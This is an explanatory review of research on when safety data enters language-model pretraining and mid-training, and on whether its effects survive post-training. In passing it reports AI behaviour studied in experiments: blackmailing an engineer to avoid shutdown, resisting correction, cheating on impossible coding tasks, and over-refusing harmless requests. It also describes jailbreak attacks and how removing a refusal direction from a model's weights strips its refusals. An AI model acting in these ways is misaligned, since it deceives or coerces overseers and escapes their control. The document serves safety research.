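Sam and colleagues describe the result after GSM8K in three different ways. They favour a start at 0% or 20% in a chart caption, roughly 20% in the accompanying text, and 20% or 60% in their summary. Only 20% appears in all three. The inconsistency matters because safety pretraining showed its main benefit on this test in the study by Maini and colleagues.

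SafeBeam usually worked best when tags were present throughout training, but this could be an effect of quantity rather than timing. A model that started using tags 60% of the way through trained on only 40% as many tokens from the tagged mixture as one that used them from the start.

The GCG attack reversed the ranking for SafeBeam. Models that had started at 20% or 60% resisted it much better than those that started earlier, which Sam and colleagues call surprising. Even with SafeBeam, then, an early start isn't always best.

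They also trained a simple classifier to tell safe pages from unsafe ones using only a model's internal activations. The earlier the safety data had started, the better the classifier did, especially when the data included tags. Yet under ordinary sampling, the models given safety data earliest were not the safest. Early data may help a model to recognise harmful text without making it less likely to write it.

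With SafeBeam, introducing safety data early slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers the models did give were helpful.

### Effects on ability

Sam and colleagues conclude that safety data does little harm to general ability and may even improve it when introduced early. Their seven benchmarks support the first claim better than the second.

| Safety data starts at | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average without TriviaQA |
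|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 41.1% |

Most of the advantage of an early start comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Without it, the model with safety data throughout and the one without any are only 0.2 points apart. The TriviaQA gap probably arises because training only on safe pages leaves out facts found on other pages, while rewritten versions of those pages put some of the facts back. If so, the early start helped by restoring missing text, and a developer who never filtered the corpus shouldn't expect the same gain.

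### Less safety data and more safe pages

A later start also meant less safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the safety mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. They take this as a sign that timing itself matters.

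More safety data can have a weaker effect than less, so this conclusion does not follow. Tice and colleagues' base models were better aligned when trained on half a billion tokens of documents at the end than on eleven times as many throughout. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, 480 billion tokens of the safety mixture might simply be a better amount than 600 billion. Random differences between single training runs could also produce a best result in the middle.

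A later start also meant more training on safe pages alone, with 120 billion tokens before a start at 20% and 360 billion before a start at 60%. Most developers, by contrast, begin with web text that includes some harmful pages. A start at 20% might work well because the model learned ordinary language first, or because it learned that language from unusually clean pages. Sam and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations with a run that used unfiltered web text for the first 120 billion tokens.

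Even the start at 60% left 240 billion tokens to go, so it was not late by the standards of annealing. The study therefore compares early with midway starts, and provides little evidence about waiting until the last tenth of the run. Minder and colleagues tested that case, using the same safety texts in the early and late versions.

### First-person reflections on web pages

For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a team led from EPFL, a Swiss university, wrote a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. They gave a Qwen model from Alibaba the constitution and the first part of a web page, and had it write a short comment in the first person. The team inserted this comment, which they call a reflection, into the page where that first part ended. They put a special token before the reflection that would later mark the assistant's turns in conversations.

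Here is a constructed example of a reflection on the forum post about fake parcel fees: "This uses a small, believable fee to steal card details. People should be able to trust the messages they receive, so I wouldn't help with it." Real reflections also cite the relevant article of the constitution. They differ from refusal dialogues because nobody on the page asks the assistant for anything.

The team added reflections to every page that scored 3 or more for harm and to an equal volume of less harmful pages, so that the model would voice values alongside both kinds of text. This came to 51.4 million pages, about 10% of the corpus. The reflections average 53 tokens each and make up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

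The harm scores came from the smaller of the two classifiers that Maini and colleagues used, which flagged many benign pages as harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 pages with the highest harm score, it judged 61% of them benign. These errors matter less for reflections than for RefuseWeb, because adding a calm comment to a harmless page leaves it harmless.

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of the model: one on ordinary text, one without the harmful pages, one with reflections from the first token, one with reflections only in the cooldown, and one with both. They trained all five at two scales, first with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

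The late version trained on ordinary pages until the cooldown, which is normally the last tenth of the run. It then trained on the annotated pages again, with the loss computed only on the reflections. The early and late versions therefore computed their loss on the same tokens, a control that Sam and colleagues lacked.

The learning rate still differed between the two versions. The early version trained on most of its reflections at the peak rate, while the late version trained on them at about half that rate on average, because the rate fell steadily to zero during the cooldown. The late stage was also less efficient because each annotated page took up a whole training sequence, so it needed 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000. Each step contained roughly 700 reflections, compared with 200 in the early version. A run that added the reflections shortly before the cooldown would help show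 how much of any difference comes from the learning rate.

### Values in dilemmas, and jailbreaks

All five versions went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, 10% of them about safety. Minder and colleagues then used ConstitutionEval, their own set of 678 questions, to test whether the models followed the constitution. Each question has four possible actions, only one of which agrees with the constitution. They also used AIRiskDilemmas, an existing set of moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. The misalignment score is how often a model prefers an action labelled as risky, such as deceiving people or seeking power.

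The table shows how much better the early version did than the late one, in percentage points.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionEval, all questions | About 9 | Similar |
| ConstitutionEval, hard questions | About 7 | About 14 |
| AIRiskDilemmas | About 4 | About 19 |
| Jailbreak attacks | Late version equal or slightly better | Late version equal or slightly better |

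Minder and colleagues interpret the growing gaps as a sign that small experiments underestimate the effect of early data. However, they compared only two scales, which differed in both the number of parameters and the amount of training. At the smaller scale, the misalignment scores of all five versions lay between 62.7% and 67.0%, so there was hardly any effect to compare with the one at the larger scale. The 7-point gap on the hard questions is also doubtful, because the version with reflections both early and late scored no better on them than the versions without early reflections.

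The 19-point gap in the larger models is harder to attribute to chance, although it rests on very few training runs. The late version shares the first nine tenths of its training with the ordinary one, and the version with both shares its first nine tenths with the early one, so they do not independently confirm the gap. But a separate run with the harmful pages removed showed no comparable improvement on the dilemmas.

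When the early versions had to choose between actions that expressed different values, they put truthfulness and justice first, while the other versions put learning and creativity first. But in dilemmas about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, the model trained on ordinary text made the fewest risky choices. That is a drawback for a developer, because a mistake in the constitution is harder to fix in a model that resists correction.

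Minder and colleagues checked the existing risk labels with two reviewers, both copies of Claude Opus 4.8, found that fewer than half were clearly correct, and kept only the dilemmas with correct labels. They also changed the order of the options, because their models chose whichever letter came first about 95% of the time. They inferred each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. When the models wrote freely, they often hedged or refused to choose. The results therefore show which action a small model rates as more likely, not what it would do if it could act.

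The ranking was different for jailbreaks. The team used eight sets of attacks and counted an attack as successful if any of five responses was harmful (one set allowed twelve attempts). Every version trained with reflections resisted attacks better than both versions without them. At the larger scale, the versions with reflections in the cooldown did best, perhaps because that training was more recent.

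Changing the SFT data had a similar effect. Adding some safety examples to SFT sharply improved resistance to jailbreaks, but increasing their share beyond 5% of the mixture barely improved it further. Varying that share from 0% to 60% had little effect on scores for the constitution and the dilemmas. Late training can apparently teach a model to refuse common attacks more easily than it can change which values the model prefers.

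A preliminary version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, had reported the opposite for jailbreaks, with early reflections making the small model safer than late ones did. A reader pointed out that most of the difference came from one set of persuasive prompts, where the attack success rate was 0% for both the early version and the ordinary model, and about 6% for the late version. The researchers agreed that their tests were too easy to support a firm ranking, and the later paper used more attacks.

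### Persona binding

Before fine-tuning, the early reflections had little visible effect. On ConstitutionEval, the larger base model with early reflections scored 52.1% and the ordinary one 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. After the same SFT, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. On the dilemmas, the gap between the two models grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points.

Minder and colleagues explain this with a theory from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. According to this theory, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then brings out one of them and refines it into the assistant. The reflections add a character whose values the developers know. Persona binding means fine-tuning the model so that the assistant speaks as that character rather than another from the corpus.

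Whether this works depends on the SFT data. In the main experiments, the Qwen model had rewritten the assistant's answers to express the constitution's values and cite its articles, much as the reflections did. When the team used the original answers to the same questions, early reflections gave no special benefit on the dilemmas. Jailbreaks also became easier. With reflections both early and late, attacks on the larger model succeeded 12% of the time after SFT on the rewritten answers and 39% after SFT on the original ones.

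Another experiment tested whether the assistant could use something it had learned only in pretraining. The team removed every SFT example that cited a particular article, then asked questions to which that article applied. The ordinary model never cited it. The model with early reflections cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, one of which it never cited. So some of what it learned from the reflections carried over into its conversations.

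The special token before each reflection may matter less than the wording of the answers. In preliminary experiments, early reflections gave no protection against jailbreaks if SFT marked the assistant's turns with a different token. But in the larger models, matching the token had only a small effect.

These results can also be explained without the theory about characters. Fine-tuning on answers that resemble the reflections might strengthen what the model learned from them, while fine-tuning on answers in another style might train it to write something else. The safety verdicts that Li, Tang and colleagues put in pretraining also gave no protection after ordinary SFT. On either explanation, a developer who adds safety data early also needs SFT data that matches it.

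Minder and colleagues also applied their SFT to the base version of SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model. SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.2% to 17.3%, close to the rates of Minder and colleagues' own models, but its attack success rate rose. This supports the suspicion that SafeLM's original fine-tuning causes many of its unnecessary refusals, and suggests that the same fine-tuning accounts for some of its safety.

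### Do early values last longer?

To test durability, the team trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, after which all of them complied with harmful requests more often. On direct requests without a jailbreak, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas also got worse, but the models with early reflections still scored better than the others.

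Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data largely restored every version's earlier scores on all three measures. This remedy is easy to apply, but only for a company that controls the fine-tuning.

The team also edited the models' weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. This broke jailbreak resistance in every version, and the models trained with reflections lost the most resistance. The models' preferred values changed less, and those trained with early reflections stayed ahead on this measure. Early training therefore had a lasting effect on which actions the models preferred, but not on how reliably they refused.

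### How the results fit together

Minder and colleagues cite the study by Sam and colleagues as evidence that earlier safety data makes models more robust. Most of that study's SafeBeam results fit this claim, but its results with ordinary sampling don't, because the safest base models and assistants were those whose safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through training. The two studies agree more on jailbreaks than the citation suggests, since neither found a clear advantage in starting safety data at the first token when using ordinary sampling.

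| | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | Rewritten pages, refusals, articles and sometimes tags | First-person reflections |
| Latest start | 60% of the run | The cooldown |
| Text before a later start | Safe pages only | Ordinary web text |
| Amount of safety data | Less with a later start | The same early or late |
| Harmful requests, ordinary sampling | Midway usually best | Late as good or better |
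| Values in dilemmas | Not tested | Early best |

The teams measured different behaviours, which plausibly explains much of the apparent conflict. A refusal is a fairly simple response, and both teams' SFT data contained many examples of it. Choosing between honesty and convenience in an unfamiliar dilemma draws on many kinds of situations, and a model has more chances to connect values with those situations if comments on them appear throughout the corpus. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

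The type of data could matter as well. Tags and reflections both attach a judgement to a page, and an early start helped each most clearly on the task it suited, which was predicting harm for tags and choosing between values for reflections. Refusal dialogues teach a response to a request. Sam and colleagues always moved them together with the rewritten pages and articles, so their experiment can't show when the dialogues themselves work best. Minder and colleagues trained a small model on reflections that gave reasons for refusing. It did better on the dilemmas than the model with standard reflections, but worse on the constitution and on jailbreaks. They tried this only from the first token, so their experiment can't show how timing affects the results.

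A late start is the reasonable default for refusal dialogues, mainly because it makes the policy easier to change. The case for an early start is stronger for texts about values, if the developer also adapts the SFT data.

A developer with enough data and computing power can add safety data both early and late. In the larger model, adding reflections throughout pretraining and again in the cooldown preserved the gains on values and improved resistance to jailbreaks compared with early reflections alone. The late stage lowered the base model's misalignment score on the dilemmas from 67.1% to 56.9% when the model had already seen reflections, but had little effect when it had trained only on ordinary text until then. However, the combined version saw every reflection twice, so part of its advantage may come from repetition.

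## Does safety data added late survive post-training?

Safety documents added in mid-training can still affect a model after SFT and reinforcement learning, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the post-training data. The effect lasts best when later stages teach the same values. In some experiments, a small amount of contradictory fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

Developers release the post-trained model, so an improvement in the mid-trained checkpoint has little value unless it survives post-training. Little pretraining comes after late data, but the model still goes through post-training, often on millions of examples. If post-training erases the late data's effect, a developer might as well save the data for SFT, where it is even easier to change. Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents still helped after SFT and preference training, but they did not use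 reinforcement learning or test the models as agents.

### Reasoning training at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the same documents in a pipeline closer to that of a commercial reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and another on the same number of documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. They mixed no other text into either set.

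All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The finished models had similar general abilities.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained with aligned documents scored best and the one trained with misaligned documents scored worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article-based questions that the documents came from. All three models scored much higher than those in the original study, which left less room for a difference.

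The researchers then ran seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models and of deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five of them. Aligned documents led to better scores in a blackmail scenario, but misaligned documents led to better scores on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs about human well-being. On every chat test, the model scored at least as well with either kind of document as it did with none. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made misalignment more salient to the model, whether the AI in them chose the aligned or the misaligned action.

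The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But chat and agent tests can only be run on a model that has already had some post-training, so it is hard to tell whether post-training erased the documents' effect on those tests or there never was one. The documents did have an effect on the multiple-choice questions, and there the aligned model's score stayed level or fell only slightly during reinforcement learning, so the effect looks narrow rather than erased. OpenAI also tried only one kind of document, and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

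### A charter for trading ships

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) keeps the documents fixed in many of its comparisons and varies the post-training. Most of its experiments use an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and has further rules for breaking ties. Another set describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The control models were trained on unrelated text.

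The team mixed the documents in equal parts with text from Olmo 3's mid-training data. They mid-trained models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens. They then gave each model 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction tuning, followed by 8,192 examples of crew assignments.

In the basic version, these examples were ambiguous. In one, only a crew called Kest is skilled enough for the voyage, and Kest also charges the least, so a clerk following the charter and a clerk saving money would both choose Kest. The team then tested the models on cases where the two clerks would choose different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter after 190 million tokens of mid-training.

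| Mid-training text | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |
| Profit documents | 5% | 0% | 38% | 92% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the choice of documents made a very large difference. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. The paper gives several token counts for these 164 examples, from 45,000 to 180,000, all far below the token count of the documents. Increasing the mid-training dose to a billion tokens raised charter-following only from 13% to 17%.

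The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both approaches equally well. Only the remaining 164 examples indicated which approach the model should follow. Even so, the documents' advantage over unrelated text shrank from 53 points to 8. In another run, a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured the cheapest crew. The two groups should roughly cancel out, but most of the benefit of mid-training still disappeared.

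Baines and colleagues write that the 2% reversed the models' preference in either direction, but their figures don't support this for the profit documents. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the largest model still chose the cheapest crew more often (46%) than the charter's crew (38%). The effect of the profit documents may have lasted better because ordinary text already teaches models to prefer lower prices.

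The model with 2% contradictory examples knew the charter and endorsed it about as readily as the model with only ambiguous examples. A developer who only asked these models about their principles would have missed the change and thought them equally faithful to the charter.

### Rules that post-training leaves out

No fine-tuning set can cover every situation, so developers hope that mid-training will fill the gaps. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that always followed the charter, but in which two of its seven rules never affected the choice. All the models learned the other five rules, even without mid-training on documents about the charter, so the documents added nothing there. On the two rules that the examples didn't test, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google,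 the figures were 37% and 26%.

Documents about the charter were more effective when they included worked examples. With ambiguous fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 22% of the time after training on unrelated text, 37% after documents that only described the charter, and 65% when about half of the documents worked through a particular assignment.

An experiment with "Python 4", an invented programming language, shows erosion more directly. The models were first given text describing eight unusual rules, then trained on examples that used only four of them and didn't contradict the rest. After 1,024 examples, use of the other four rules had fallen from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest.

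For reinforcement learning, the team used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They trained its base version on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to Google's finished assistant, so the documents' effect did not have to survive the assistant's original post-training. The team then trained the model on ambiguous assignments. With SFT, charter documents raised charter-following by 20 or 34 points, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points. The model still had the information from mid-training but often didn't act on it. When it could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

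### Model Spec Midtraining

Chloe Li and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2026 for a method called Model Spec Midtraining. It trains a model on documents that explain the values behind a desired behaviour, then fine-tunes it on examples of that behaviour. Baines and colleagues reproduced two of the experiments.

In one, the documents connect a liking for cream cheese either with affordability or with America, and fine-tuning then teaches only the liking. If the documents shape what the model learns from fine-tuning, the same cream-cheese examples should make one model care more about low prices and the other more favourable to America. However, the documents might have that effect without any fine-tuning. To separate the two, let T be the strength of the value, with M for the documents and F for the cream-cheese fine-tuning. The extra effect of combining them is

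[T(M, F) − T(no M, F)] − [T(M, no F) − T(no M, no F)]

Across six models and two values, the effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and not significant in five. Llama showed an effect for America (0.16) but not for affordability, and Mistral-Nemo showed the opposite. The documents can shape what fine-tuning teaches, but a developer could not have predicted for which models and values.

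The other experiment is more directly about safety. It measures how often a model shows agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something seriously harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team re-tested Li and colleagues' released models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 67% before the method, 48% after fine-tuning alone, and 3% with both documents and fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 51%, 14% and 11%, so adding the documents reduced the rate much less.

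The team then trained their own versions, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that contradicted the specification. Qwen2.5's rate rose from 6% to 31% with documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When 20% of the answers contradicted the specification, even the model with documents reached 67%.

This test is more realistic than the one with ships, because nearly all the remaining examples taught the desired behaviour. The contradictory answers still did considerable damage, but the documents' advantage shrank only from 38 points to 34. A small conflict in post-training therefore doesn't always cancel the benefit of mid-training.

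### Constitution documents at Anthropic

The best evidence that an effect can last through reinforcement learning comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

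To test persistence, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- generic SFT only
- constitution documents, then the same generic SFT
- constitution documents, then SFT focused on harmlessness
- constitution documents, then SFT on questions about the model's values

All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout.

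The reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents encouraged, so this was a favourable test. It doesn't show that the effect would survive long training on mathematics and code, where the reward is unrelated to harm. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Careful SFT data can also greatly reduce misalignment without any documents. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advises people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misalignment rate fell from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm. The experiments started from different models and misalignment rates, so they don't show whether documents or chats work better, but a developer should try improving the SFT data before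 paying for a mid-training stage.

### Why the results differ

Ordinary SFT does not necessarily erase what a model learned just before it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens about a "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token, in which AIs may misbehave. They next trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned this mode. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, using a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode.

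Outside that mode, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. The link between the token and misbehaviour therefore survived the conversations and limited what the model learned from the harmful advice. But the result did not reliably hold in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, which explicitly tells the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, reduced such advice further.

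The kind of post-training also matters. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion for animals, general SFT greatly reduced the effect, but reinforcement learning with a general quality score did not. They suggest that their SFT result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant. But they say this experiment started from the base model, so the explanation doesn't fit.

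| Study | Mid-training documents | Post-training | Closeness of tests to documents | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of AI scenarios | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning | From near-identical scenarios to agent tasks | Effect on the closest questions, little elsewhere |
| Baines and colleagues, ships | 190 million tokens about a charter | Instruction tuning, then 8,192 assignments | Same invented world | Large effect with ambiguous examples, small after a 2% conflict |
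| Model Spec Midtraining, reproduced by Baines and colleagues | Explanations of a specification | About 10,000 examples | Agent scenarios | Less misalignment, even with a 2% conflict |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | SFT, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Agent scenarios unlike the documents | Lead kept throughout |
| O'Brien, Young and colleagues | 300 million tokens about a quarantine mode | 200,000 conversations, then harmful advice | Similar advice and broader tests | Less misbehaviour at 120 billion parameters |
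| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,400 documents about animal welfare | General SFT or reinforcement learning | New questions on the same subject | Much less after SFT, little change after reinforcement learning |

The number of tokens doesn't explain the pattern, since OpenAI's 340 million had little effect on agents. The similarity between the tests and the training data explains OpenAI's results but not Anthropic's, where the documents helped in situations they did not describe.

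A more likely explanation is how well the documents matched the post-training. The constitution documents describe Claude itself, and the training that followed developed the same character, much as in the persona binding of Minder and colleagues. The documents OpenAI used describe various fictional AIs, and its post-training taught mathematics and code. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents had a larger effect when they linked compassion to AI assistants than when they only praised compassion. But no team has tested this explanation directly by combining each kind of document with each kind of post-training.

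### From documents to refusal dialogues

These studies used mostly synthetic documents, and none of them isolates the effect of refusal dialogues, but some of the findings probably apply to them. Worked cases helped the ship clerks more than descriptions did, and a refusal dialogue is a worked case. When Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents into chats, models learned facts about the constitution less well, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour. Refusal is a behaviour, so using the dialogue format may do little harm.

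But late refusal dialogues may be redundant, because ordinary safety SFT already includes refusals of common harmful requests, and the ship clerks learned every rule demonstrated in fine-tuning with or without the documents. The dialogues would be most useful for kinds of harm that SFT leaves out, though the results for the missing charter rules suggest they would only partly succeed. They are therefore better as a supplement to safety SFT than as a replacement.

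Contradictory examples are a practical risk, because a large SFT set could easily contain a few hundred helpful answers to requests the model should refuse. Removing them might protect refusals more than adding dialogues in mid-training. Removing them would not be enough alone, since even fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened refusal in Maini and colleagues' models.

It is not yet known whether the effect of refusal dialogues added late survives reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. To find out, a developer could add the same dialogues to one model's mid-training and another's SFT, give both models that reinforcement learning, and then test them on harmful and harmless requests. A third model should get unrelated documents in mid-training as a control, because even those can change how often a model refuses. After training on documents about trading ships, GLM-4.5-Air refused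 somewhat more harmless requests, while its refusals of harmful ones hardly changed.

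## Is a model pretrained on instructions still a base model?

A model pretrained on instructions is still a base model as developers use the label, because it hasn't gone through post-training. Whether it is still a general model of what people write is less certain and seems to depend on the prompt. It may respond to a bare question much as an assistant would, but still continue a memoir very well when given 500 words of it.

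The distinction matters for research on post-training, which compares models before and after it. If a model already behaved in some ways like an assistant before post-training, researchers can easily misjudge what post-training did.

### Three meanings of the term

In the loosest sense of the term, a base model is any checkpoint from before post-training, however much instruction data it was trained on. Developers decide where post-training begins, so they could move a set of conversations from SFT to mid-training, change almost nothing else, and call the result a base model.

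Other people use "base model" to mean a model that has learned only by predicting the next token. A model pretrained on instruction data fits this definition too, but so does a model that has been through SFT, which also trains by next-token prediction. Only preference training and reinforcement learning would disqualify a model. Singh holds a similar view. He thinks the usual names for the training stages have become muddled, and prefers to divide training into supervised learning, which uses next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning.

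The strictest meaning is a faithful predictor of human-written text, which gives each continuation about the probability that a person would write it. Researchers need such a model to simulate many kinds of writers, or to find out what a network can learn from human writing alone. Synthetic instruction data pulls a model away from this, but not equally for every prompt. Suppose a fraction s of the training documents is instruction data and the rest is web pages. After a text x, a perfect predictor of this mixture would give the next token y the probability

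p(y | x) = (1 − w) · p_web(y | x) + w · p_inst(y | x)

w = s · p_inst(x) / [(1 − s) · p_web(x) + s · p_inst(x)]

Here w is the probability that a document beginning with x is instruction data. If 1% of the documents are instruction data, and these open with a bare mathematics question 500 times as often as web pages do, then w for such a question is 5 / 5.99, or 83%. If web pages follow the question with an answer 40% of the time and instruction data always does, the model should assign an answer a probability of 90%. But instruction data hardly ever opens like a memoir, so for a memoir w is close to zero and the added data barely changes the model's predictions.

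Real networks predict imperfectly, and a behavior learned from one kind of text can spread to others. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only on poems also began to write recipes on request. The formula therefore shows where to expect the largest changes, but it can't rule out changes elsewhere.

Another problem with the strict meaning is that "human-written text" has no fixed composition. By Singh's count, web text made up about 85% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and about half for Llama 3, but only 15% for Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's base model was trained without synthetic text, so it may predict human writing well and still be a poor guide to the average web page, because so much of its training data was code and science.

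### Base models that refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests without fine-tuning, although in 2024 most researchers assumed that models learn to refuse them only in fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%.

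They also looked for the mechanism. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and a is an activation, they can remove the direction with

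a′ = a − (a · r) r

or strengthen it by adding a multiple of r to a.

Kissane and colleagues computed r from 32 pairs of requests, once in each base model and once in its chat model. Adding either version made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and harmless ones too. Removing r from Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated their refusals. In these two models, chat fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

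LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the model also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas those of Vicuna, a chat model built on it, were long and moralising. When the researchers added the direction they had found in the base model, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which they call an incompetent refusal. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing.

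This contrast suggests that a model can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts, but that later training data may have given newer models a more assistant-like way of refusing. However, LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model and sometimes repeated the request instead of answering. Because it is the only model from before ChatGPT in the comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from its data and how much from its ability.

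Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. Kissane and colleagues later tested Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on a published corpus. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and the assistant. When they added Vicuna's opening, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these were incompetent refusals.

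### What "trained on the internet" means

Readers of the post disputed whether these were base models at all. One suspected that the developers had given them some safety fine-tuning before release. Kissane and colleagues credit another commenter, Lawrence Chan, with pointing out that modern pretraining corpora may contain synthetic data or have been filtered, which could explain the behavior without undisclosed fine-tuning. According to Alibaba's report, Qwen2's pretraining data included synthetic text from earlier Qwen models as well as the instruction data. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce unsafe utterances. The Qwen2 report doesn't describe Qwen 1.5's training data, but several commenters thought it was probably similar.

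Someone in the thread argued that such models still learn to predict the next word on the internet, and that it doesn't matter much if instruction data comes at the end. The answer was that private instruction sets and text generated by Qwen models don't come from the internet, though nobody disputed that the models learn to predict the next word.

Both sides had a point, because they were defending different claims. Kissane and colleagues showed that chat fine-tuning did not introduce refusal into these particular models, and any checkpoint from before post-training is enough to support that claim. Showing that models learn to refuse by predicting human writing would require a model trained only on human writing. Only LLaMA 1 and Pythia come close, and their refusals were the least assistant-like.

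Refusal alone doesn't prove that a corpus contains chatbot text. One commenter noted that human assistants often decline improper requests, and that a model would probably predict fewer scruples for a "henchman" than for an "assistant". A researcher could test this by changing only the speaker's label. If the refusals disappear for the henchman, the model may just be predicting how people in different roles behave. If the henchman also begins with "As an AI", the model has probably learned from chatbots.

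Another commenter suggested that filtering alone could cause refusals. If a developer deletes pages where someone grants a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining examples. The commenter later stopped proposing this as the main explanation because of LLaMA 1, but filtering may still contribute to refusals in newer models.

### Chosen data and crawled transcripts

A developer who adds instruction data on purpose knows how much of it there is, can concentrate it near the end of training, and can train a second model without it. Chatbot transcripts that a crawler collects are instead spread through the corpus in unknown amounts, often among forum comments praising or criticizing the answers.

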